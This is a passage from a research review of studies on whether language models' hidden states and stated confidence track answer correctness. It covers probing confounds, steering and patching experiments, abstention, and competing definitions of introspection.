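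Villuri and colleagues report that when models answer in their own words, ten features of the visible answer predict correctness on new datasets at least as well as probes of hidden states do. Crude automatic grading of answers also created an apparent signal, which persisted when the researchers applied the probe to other data.

Their yes-or-no logic test was better controlled, because the correct verdicts were exact and the answer was always one word. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion, and 0.64 for a separate text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for comparison. Some of the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones in a different order, for instance with "module" and "application" swapped, and the probe still had an AUROC of about 0.90 on these. Vocabulary could hardly explain this,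 so the model must have computed something about whether the conclusion followed.

This is good evidence of knowledge, but most of that knowledge was already visible in the model's output probabilities, which ranked the conclusions well. Moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. A second test provides slightly more evidence of hidden knowledge. Its prompts described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position, which alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. On short paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output probabilities. On paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54.

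### Questions that most models get wrong

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach and colleagues tried to predict each model's errors from other models' hidden states, to find out whether probes merely detect hard questions. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. One probe, for example, predicted Qwen's errors from Llama's hidden states at the end of the question. Qwen can't affect Llama's hidden states, so this probe could use only the question and Llama's processing of it.

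Over the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage. In a version of the comparison that included a larger Qwen model's hidden states, Gemma's own probe for trivia beat the best alternative by 0.018 AUROC, Llama's tied with the best alternative, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 0.010 behind. A probe also kept much of its success on factual questions when the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, which suggests that it relied partly on how familiar the topic was.

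Other researchers reached similar conclusions without using another model's hidden states in this way. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict correctness from records of which answers several models got right. To find out which information mattered, they also trained versions that were given only the question, or the question and the letter of the chosen option. Ashuach and colleagues report that these predictors did about as well as probes built for one model. They also cite Seo and colleagues, who attribute much of probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions.

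Xia and colleagues used an even simpler baseline. To predict whether a model would fail to name a word, they took the average failure rate of the other five models on that word. This baseline had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the probe. For Chinese words, a classifier with four basic features, including a word's frequency and length, also beat every probe.

The comparison with the other models is somewhat unfair to the probe, because their average failure rate comes from actual attempts, while the probe has to predict failure from a single pass through the prompt. If a definition is misleading, all the models will tend to fail, and the average will reflect that. Xia and colleagues conclude that a probe can still be a useful warning signal, since it needs no other models, but that their probe is not evidence of self-knowledge beyond a shared sense of difficulty.

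### Where models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues point out that a shared pattern of errors could hide a signal specific to one model. Their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Anything in Llama's hidden states that predicts Llama's success will therefore usually predict Qwen's success too. To remove this overlap, the researchers kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

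A model's own probe now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it had no advantage on maths. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15. The researchers suggest that this reflects retrieval from memory, which differs between models, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mainly on the problem.

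They put the factual advantage at about 5%, but this is not a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

share closed = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

If the best other probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the model's own probe has 0.53, the share of the gap closed is 0.03 / 0.50, or 6%. With the larger Qwen model included, the differences in AUROC for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Calculated from the published percentages, the AUROCs of the models' own probes on these questions were only about 0.50 to 0.57. The models' own probes had a consistent advantage, but they could barely predict which of the two models would be right.

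The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Llama's hidden states contain a signal that Llama is about to succeed. Over all questions, this signal also helps predict Qwen's success, so a probe trained on those states to predict Qwen's success will learn to use it. On questions that only one of the models gets right, however, the signal predicts the wrong outcome. Part of the own-model advantage may come from this disadvantage. But the disadvantage exists only if Llama's hidden states contain information about Llama in particular, so the result is still evidence of a small signal specific to each model.

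Defenders' stronger reply is that these comparisons test for self-knowledge, not knowledge. If Llama's hidden states also indicate that Canberra is the capital of Australia, this does not show that Qwen lacks the information. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, a probe on the hidden states of a different model, Phi-3.5, classified the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.99. Phi-3.5 had computed which conclusions were valid, but this does not mean the first model had failed to. A shared signal counts against hidden knowledge only if it reflects how hard the question is, because a signal that indicates which answer is right means that each model has the knowledge.

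### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success. Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison, and their probes still tended to score right answers higher. The comparisons with other models' hidden states used probes given only the question, so they don't challenge these results.

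In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin made comparisons both across and within questions. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion weights and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It received a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and only from responses that had not stated an answer by then.

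The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probability, but question length and the number of proof steps alone reached 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions that each needed three or four steps, and fixed the analysis in advance. On these questions, token probabilities and six facts about the question together reached 0.681, and the hidden states reached 0.683. Combining all of them gave 0.734, but the gain over token probabilities and question facts was not clearly different from zero.

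Difficulty could not fully explain the probe's performance. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the simpler baseline. Kirin's further checks pointed to the answer's position in the response as another explanation. The right answer usually came later than the wrong one. In those pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 76% of the time, compared with only 52% in the remaining pairs.

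The probe may therefore have been detecting that the model was rushing to a conclusion. This was also visible in the text, since a simple classifier given only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens picked the right response 75% of the time. On school maths problems and on another version of the model, the probe did not clearly beat chance within questions.

Holding the question constant rules out difficulty as an explanation, but the responses can still differ in other ways. Pace is less of a problem for Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe compared short answers such as company names. Their results could still reflect how strongly the model associates a name with the subject of the question, whether or not that name is the right answer.

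### Strong associations that lead to wrong answers

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. A model may have learned a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago, which helps it complete a sentence about where he studied or lived. The same association may lead it to say that he was born there. A probe that detects the use of strong associations will classify both answers as correct. It will be better at detecting wrong answers about an obscure person, because the model has learned almost nothing about that person and is doing little more than guessing.

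To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences about people and things, each with a known correct ending. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later positions in the text and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning it depended heavily on the subject. They classed the rest as unassociated.

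For each kind of error, they trained probes to distinguish it from correct answers. They also tested token probability and the number of monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
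| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia visits | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Probes on the hidden states identified unassociated errors well, but so did a count of Wikipedia visits, which contains no information about the model. In these cases, a probe may largely be detecting that the subject is obscure. On associated errors, the visit count and token probability were useless, and the probes did only moderately well.

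A high overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors, so a single probe that matched the best figure in each column would have an AUROC of about 0.89 on all errors, even though it would often miss the associated ones. Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, which users are most likely to ask about. They made up 14% of responses for roughly the most popular third of subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular.

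The researchers also trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 correct answers, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. After the same training with associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors. Training can change a model's hidden states as well as how it uses them, so this is a separate sign that associated errors are hard to tell from correct answers.

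Hidden states may still contain some information about truth. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, and token probability could not supply that information. The probes also used hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written its answer, and the best probe used the last layer. Correctness is usually easier to detect in the middle layers and at the answer tokens, so a probe placed there might distinguish more of the associated errors.

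Cheang and colleagues counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does, which guaranteed some similarity to correct answers. They acknowledge this for the flow of information from the subject's name, but point out that disrupting the hidden states at the name or at the end of the prompt also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. Their results are therefore good evidence that probes struggle with this kind of error, but they don't show how much better a probe on the finished answer would do.

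### The model's own verdict

A probe could also be detecting whether the model would endorse its answer. Models' verdicts on their own answers are right more often than chance, so a probe trained on correctness can succeed by reading the verdict. In an invented example, a model has given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and a researcher asks it whether each one is correct:

| | Model endorses | Model rejects |
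|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 |

Suppose a probe gives a score of 1 to every answer the model endorses and 0 to every answer the model rejects. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.70, although it has no information about correctness beyond the model's verdict. A researcher can discover this only from the cases in which the verdict is wrong. Among the 10 right answers that the model rejects and the 50 wrong answers it endorses, the probe ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

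Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran this test on four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model answered each maths problem and question about film actors eight times. For questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu chose one of each at random and saved the hidden state at the last token of each answer. In a separate step, Lu asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to measure this self-judgement. Lu kept only pairs in which, for each answer, either "Yes" or "No" had a probability of at least 0.7.

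The simplest probe in the study was the direction found by subtracting the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. It scored each answer by how far the answer's hidden state lay along that direction. Lu fitted the probe without using the self-judgements, either on maths and then tested it on films, or the reverse. In all eight tests, when self-judgement and correctness conflicted, the probe tended to follow self-judgement, ranking wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The AUROC for this reversed ranking was between 0.567 and 0.874.

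Lu also used all four groups of answers to separate the two influences. He computed a self-judgement direction by comparing endorsed with rejected answers, weighting right and wrong ones equally, and a correctness direction by comparing right with wrong answers, weighting endorsed and rejected ones equally. In the conflicting cases, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdicts in the other subject with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441.

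The difference between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for the response's length and probability, and it appeared again on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Moving between subjects doesn't fully explain the difference, because even on new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases (Llama-3.1-8B on maths).

It may seem odd that a direction fitted to correctness, with self-judgement balanced out, should get correctness backwards. In Lu's simple model of the hidden states, being right adds a vector c and being wrong subtracts it, while endorsement adds a vector s and rejection subtracts it. Lu's correctness direction is then 2c. The difference in average score between right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses is:

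2c · [(c − s) − (−c + s)] = 4(c·c − c·s)

This is negative whenever c·s is greater than c·c, which happens if the self-judgement vector s is large and points partly the same way as the correctness vector c. The hidden states would then contain information about correctness, but self-judgement would outweigh it along a direction based on averages. A classifier fitted to separate right from wrong answers could do better by using the part of c that is perpendicular to s.

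This gives defenders their best reply to Lu, because logistic probes trained on one kind of question can use that part, and Lu did not test them. The study covers only cases with clear verdicts, on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. It does not estimate how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use. It still shows that a direction can carry over to new subjects without being a direction for truth, which removes one of the usual arguments that such a direction represents truth.

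If probes do mainly detect the model's judgement of its own answer, much of the gap between probes and stated confidence is less surprising. The model would express the same information if asked whether its answer was correct, but would fail to turn that judgement into an accurate number. The results of Gekhman and colleagues count against this as a complete explanation, because their probe ranked answers better than P(True) did. But P(True) measures the model's judgement only through its response to one particular question. A probe trained on thousands of marked answers might measure the same judgement more accurately, and so rank answers better without detecting any knowledge of the facts that the judgement left out.

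## Experiments that alter the confidence signal

Probes don't show whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The temperature of a car's exhaust pipe predicts how hard the engine is working, but heating the pipe doesn't make the engine work harder. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers alter the hidden states and check whether the output changes.

Kumaran and colleagues found this difference when they studied how models produce confidence ratings. Their probes could predict both whether an answer was correct and what rating the model would give, using hidden states at many points in the text. At some of those points, changing the hidden state had no effect on the rating.

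### Four ways to intervene

Most of these experiments use prompts with a similar layout. The question comes first, then the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating. The prompt ends with a cue such as "Confidence:", so the next token the model writes is its rating.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state. Researchers usually average the hidden states from answers that the model rated highly, subtract the average from answers that it rated low, and add a multiple of the difference in a new run:

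h′ = h + αv, where v = (average h at high confidence) − (average h at low confidence)

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the model towards low confidence. If the rating rises and falls with α, the hidden state at that point can influence the rating. But steering may push a model further than its own processing would, so the experiment doesn't show what the direction normally does.

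In patching, the researchers first overwrite the model's answer with an average of other answers, so that the model can't judge the original. They then copy in one hidden state from the undamaged run. If the confidence rating recovers, that state held enough information to produce it. In the reverse test, they replace one hidden state in an intact run with an average to see whether the rating depends on that state.

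Swapping copies a hidden state from a model's run on one question into its run on another. Suppose the model is sure of its answer about Glasgow and unsure of its answer about a handball player. If the state just after the answer encodes confidence, copying that state from the handball run into the Glasgow run should lower the confidence rating, even though the Glasgow question and answer stay the same. Swaps between two equally confident runs show how much disruption comes from inserting any state from another run.

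Attention carries information between positions in the text, and attention blocking switches it off between two chosen positions. If blocking attention from "Confidence:" to the line break changes the rating, some of the information behind the rating normally passes between those two positions.

### When the rating takes shape

Kumaran and colleagues used all four methods, mainly on Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, by attending to the earlier question and answer, or it might assess the answer as soon as it is complete and store the result. The hidden state at the line break after the answer can help distinguish these possibilities, because information flows only forwards and that state can't reflect the later request.

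Steering at the line break could strongly raise or lower the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at "Confidence:" also changed the ratings, but its effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect one token after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word. Swapping a low-confidence state into the line break also lowered the rating of a confident answer, and by more than swapping in an equally confident state did.

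Damaging the answer lowered even confident ratings to the lowest category. Restoring the hidden state at the line break recovered part of the original confidence. Restoring the hidden state at "Confidence:" in a late layer recovered nearly all of it, but this result is not very informative, because the model computes the rating directly from that state.

Kumaran and colleagues then used attention blocking to trace how the information reaches the rating, with a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from "Confidence:" to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control. Blocking attention from "Confidence:" to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came at earlier layers. So the information seems to pass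 from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating. But most ratings stayed the same under each block, and with the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no measurable effect. The information may have taken other routes through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe the stored signal as the main pathway, not the only one.

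The stored signal also contains more than the probability of the answer. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in confidence ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this to show that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But this evaluation did not make the ratings more accurate than token probability alone, which ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the ratings.

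Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested whether the same signal helps a model notice its mistakes in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). They showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. Gemma judged 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones to be correct. Token probability did not predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe at the line break reached at least 0.89, even though the line break came before the question about correctness. When the researchers damaged the answer and restored the state at the line break, Gemma's ability to reject errors also recovered.

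The model therefore seems to use one stored evaluation for both its rating and its verdict, and the rating omits part of that evaluation. The omitted part is mostly information about the verdict here, since every answer in that comparison was wrong and the probe was predicting the model's verdict rather than whether the answer was right. It may also include a little information about correctness. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new one would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the output signals did no better than chance.

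The term "self-evaluation" may also overstate what the model is doing. As with P(True), the model may be judging its answer much as it would judge anyone else's, since the same words would produce the same hidden states whoever wrote them.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar reached a less favourable view of stated confidence, using Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. They gave the models each problem 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual share at 0.80. With a different prompt, they asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem instead of solving it, and trained a second probe to predict the rating.

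Miao and Ungar compared the two probes by measuring the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that its confidence errors come from failing to use the information about accuracy that it already has.

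Perpendicular weights do not by themselves show that two signals are unrelated. Imagine a hidden state of only two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. An accuracy probe with weights (1, 0) reads the first number, and a confidence probe with weights (0, 1) reads the second. The cosine between the weights is 0, but the probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.8. In general, for weights w₁ and w₂:

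correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the numbers in the hidden state. In the example its rows are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), so the top of the fraction is 0.8 and the bottom is 1. Leaving out Σ gives the formula for the cosine. The two formulas agree if the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and equally variable, which one can't assume of a language model. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also usually have a cosine near 0.

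Miao and Ungar's appendix has better evidence that the two signals were weakly related in these models, which the cosine alone could not have shown. They found several directions for each signal and looked for the combinations of the two sets whose outputs were most strongly correlated, a test that takes Σ into account. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, a probe for stated confidence kept at least 96% of its explanatory power.

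Miao and Ungar also compared two kinds of prompt. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its chances of solving a problem, the direction from low to high confidence had a cosine of up to +0.26 with the direction from low to high accuracy. When the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem gets mistaken for confidence.

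The experiment does not fully support the name. The combined prompt had the model give its rating before solving the problem, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so written reasoning could not have caused the reversal. The reversal may come from the instruction to solve the problem, or just from the different wording at the end of the two prompts.

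Steering along the confidence direction moved Llama's average rating on maths problems from 45 down to 18 or up to 86. A direction taken from maths also shifted ratings on trivia, and one taken from a base model shifted the ratings of the assistant built from it. Miao and Ungar then used their accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, and steered the model just enough to make it state roughly that number. Calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

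This confirms that the hidden states contain useful information about accuracy and that researchers can control the rating. But the researchers built the link between the two themselves, using a probe trained on graded answers. They could have used the same method to make the model state any other number, such as one based on a count of Wikipedia visits. The improvement therefore does not show that the model has its own pathway for carrying the accuracy signal to the rating and that this pathway had failed.

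### Components that push ratings up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings, using two assistants with about three billion weights each. When a model had given a wrong answer with high confidence, they replaced that answer in the prompt with the right one and asked for the rating again. They selected the errors for which this sharply lowered the model's confidence and traced the components responsible.

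The effect came from a small part of each model, mostly in the middle and late layers. A set of 3,000 connections, out of more than 500,000, was enough to reproduce most of it, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. The most important components were largely the same for different sets of questions, and few of them were also among the most important for retrieving the answer.

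It may seem strange that the right answer should lower a model's confidence. To see whether correctness mattered at all, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements. In one case Qwen had said that Henry Feilden was an architect. The table gives the replacements for that question, with the average change over many questions in the gap between the model's scores for high and low ratings:

| Replacement for "architect" | Average change |
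|---|---|
| "politician" (right) | −8.50 |
| "political leader" (right, in other words) | −8.24 |
| "priest" (plausible but wrong) | −7.71 |
| "board game" (unrelated) | −8.68 |

All four kinds of replacement lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true". But a model that evaluated whether each answer was true, and did so incorrectly, could produce much the same result. If it mistakes Feilden for an architect, it should give low confidence to both "politician" and "priest". The researchers had also excluded the errors for which the right answer raised confidence. The ten most important components in those cases were entirely different, so a right answer can raise the model's confidence through other components.

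Fixing the ten main components at average values cut Llama's calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018. An ordinary rescaling of its ratings, fitted to graded answers, brought the error down to 0.008, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim to improve on such methods. They did not measure AUROC, so the adjusted ratings may still do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

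*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), a still smaller study, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles about objects hidden in boxes. For example, if a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not the white one, it might be in the blue box, but this isn't certain. In cases like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 27% of the time when it could say "I don't know". When it had to give a score from 1 to 5, it wrongly chose 5 in 80% of cases.

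They then used a tool that breaks a model's activity into many small features, and found 20 that pushed it towards words like "might". Suppressing these features removed nearly all its hedging. Suppressing the features most specific to certainty changed nothing, which suggests that certainty is the model's default. Boosting the uncertainty features to three times their strength corrected 32 of 34 errors in confidence expressed in words and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical score. In the cases with numerical errors, the model had given the score of 5 an average probability of 0.95, and the boost was too weak to overcome it. A signal can therefore control a model's hedging and whether it abstains while hardly affecting its stated number.

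### Confidence and the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied abstention in larger models. They asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' token probabilities and stated confidence. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. In all four models, both measures from the first round helped predict which questions the model would decline in the second. Stated confidence added to the prediction even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

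The researchers also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it literally. The researchers rescaled GPT-4o's token probabilities to match its accuracy and estimated that, when 80% confident, the model would abstain half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

To test cause and effect directly, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a change in the model's confidence and 26% to a change in how it turns confidence into a decision.

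These shares are less informative than they look. To build the steering direction, the researchers compared questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were close. They used the same gap in probability to measure the change in confidence. But the model always picks its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when that gap is negative, and a change in the gap is almost the same as a change in the decision. The experiment shows that researchers can control abstention by changing the model's internal activations, but not that the model decides whether to abstain by estimating how likely it is to be right.

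A later experiment avoids this problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Each model then received its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probability predicted both the choice and correctness about equally well.

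This kind of gap could appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model shows every answer it rates above 70 and withholds the rest, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly (AUROC of 1), however badly they predict correctness. For the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC of 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49).

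The same difference appeared in the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B just after its answer. A probe on those states predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC for the choice was 0.68. Most of the signal about the choice therefore emerged once the model had answered, but before anything indicated that it would have to choose.

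Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 as it chose whether to answer or abstain. He took the direction that separated high from low ratings in the first round and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more. This direction came from ratings the model gave before the option to abstain was introduced, so it was not derived from the decision itself. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the choice is sensitive to both signals.

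Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reports how ready the model is to commit to its answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) complicates this conclusion. The researchers studied three 32-billion-weight models that reason at length before answering. In about 87% of responses, the models proposed only one answer but often went back to check it several times. The researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9 after each proposal and derived a confidence direction from the ratings. They derived a commitment direction by comparing the final proposal, after which the model stopped, with the earlier ones.

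Steering along the confidence direction changed how likely the model was to continue with a word like "Wait" or "But" about as effectively as steering along the commitment direction. Continuing to steer after a proposal in the middle of the reasoning shortened responses by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. The commitment direction had less effect on the rating, however. In Olmo 3 32B, going from negative to positive steering along the commitment direction moved the rating by only 1.1 points, compared with 4.7 along the confidence direction.

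If stated confidence simply reported a model's readiness to commit, steering the model towards commitment should raise it. However, the commitment direction may not capture readiness. In Olmo, it mainly raised the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning, which can happen without changing how the model assesses the answer. Cheng and colleagues also saw models settle on an answer while remarking that they had already spent a lot of time on it, so a model can commit without being confident. They add that the steering results do not show that models use the confidence direction to the same extent without steering.

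### Self-evaluation, failed readout or readiness to commit

If stated confidence reports the model's evaluation of its answer, that would explain why the rating depends on a hidden state formed just after the answer, and why the same state predicts the model's later verdict. This account doesn't require the evaluation to be accurate. It has more trouble explaining why the stated number is, at best, a rough report of that evaluation. Gemma's ratings predicted its verdicts much less well than its hidden states did, and boosting Qwen3-4B's uncertainty features hardly changed its score.

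A failed readout would explain why probes often rank answers better than stated confidence does. Studies without such interventions also support this idea. Goel and colleagues found that hidden states contained a clear signal that earlier reasoning had gone wrong, while stated confidence behaved like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats stated confidence as a channel separate from token probability, but describes its analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

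A readout can fail only if the model has an accuracy signal it can use. Miao and Ungar steered along the direction for stated confidence, not the one for accuracy, so they did not show that the accuracy signal affects the model's behaviour. The signal could be a by-product of question difficulty. In Kumaran's study, the correctness probe did no better than stated confidence and token probability combined. In the earlier abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues found no further information about correctness in Gemma's hidden states that predicted when it would abstain. These results come from factual questions with a few options. Models may have more information to leave out of their stated confidence on maths problems, where Miao and Ungar found their strongest signal.

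Readiness to commit is the best explanation of why ratings predict a model's choices better than they predict its accuracy, but it is hard to distinguish from mistaken belief. A model that believes its answer is right will rate it highly and be willing to stand by it, whether or not the answer is right. Lu's probes are open to both readings, because they followed the model's self-judgement when that conflicted with correctness. Removing what token probability can predict does not resolve the ambiguity, because a mistaken belief could remain. Kumaran allows for this possibility. He denies that stated confidence is organised mainly around truth, but not that it is a form of confidence.

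Changing the penalty for a wrong answer could show whether a model's confidence rating reports its estimate of being right or its readiness to commit to an answer. A larger penalty should make the model less ready to commit but leave its estimate unchanged, so ratings that fell as the penalty rose would be reports of readiness. The closest existing evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who found that small Qwen models often rated their confidence at 90 or more and then declined to answer when a wrong answer carried a penalty. That counts against treating the rating as a report of readiness, although the models rated almost everything so highly that their ratings could hardly have followed any signal closely.

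## Tests of whether models can consult their own states

The steering and patching experiments show that a model's confidence rating depends on its hidden states, but so does everything else the model writes, so this dependence is not enough to make the rating introspective. When a model labels a film review as positive, the label also depends on its hidden states, but it describes the review. An introspective report has to describe the model's own state, and researchers disagree about what else it requires.

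### Two definitions and one temperature setting

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This rules out much of what models write about themselves. When asked how it had written a short poem about elephants, Google's Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it has no way of doing. Gemini was probably imitating how human writers describe their work.

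Their second example concerns the temperature setting. Gemini can't read this setting directly, but a higher temperature makes its text more varied. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative, and estimated that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the report.

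Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, disagree that Gemini introspects when it estimates its own sampling temperature. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature, wakes her and shows her the thermometer. If she then reports a fever, her internal state has caused an accurate report, but she has not introspected. Song and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any process that needs no more computation and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation. Anyone can read Gemini's text and guess its temperature, so Gemini's estimate isn't introspection under their definition.

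They also tested the accuracy of such estimates in four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's, and did no better than chance at either. Reports this inaccurate would rarely satisfy even the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy.

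Under the stricter definition, whether a model's stated confidence counts as introspection would, oddly, depend on how good other people's tools are. Once a model has processed a question, running a trained probe on its hidden states takes very little compute. If the probe ranks answers better than the stated confidence does, the stated confidence is not introspection, even if it comes directly from an internal evaluation of the answer. Song and colleagues could reply that a probe trained on thousands of marked answers counts as special knowledge, but their definition doesn't settle this.

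### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by asking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. A typical question was what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it were asked to continue a list of countries. The model had to predict this without first reasoning in writing. The researchers then gave it the list in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

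Before being trained on examples of their own behaviour, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on that model's behaviour. They tested the models on new kinds of prompts, such as lists of animals after training on encyclopedia passages.

| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
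|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
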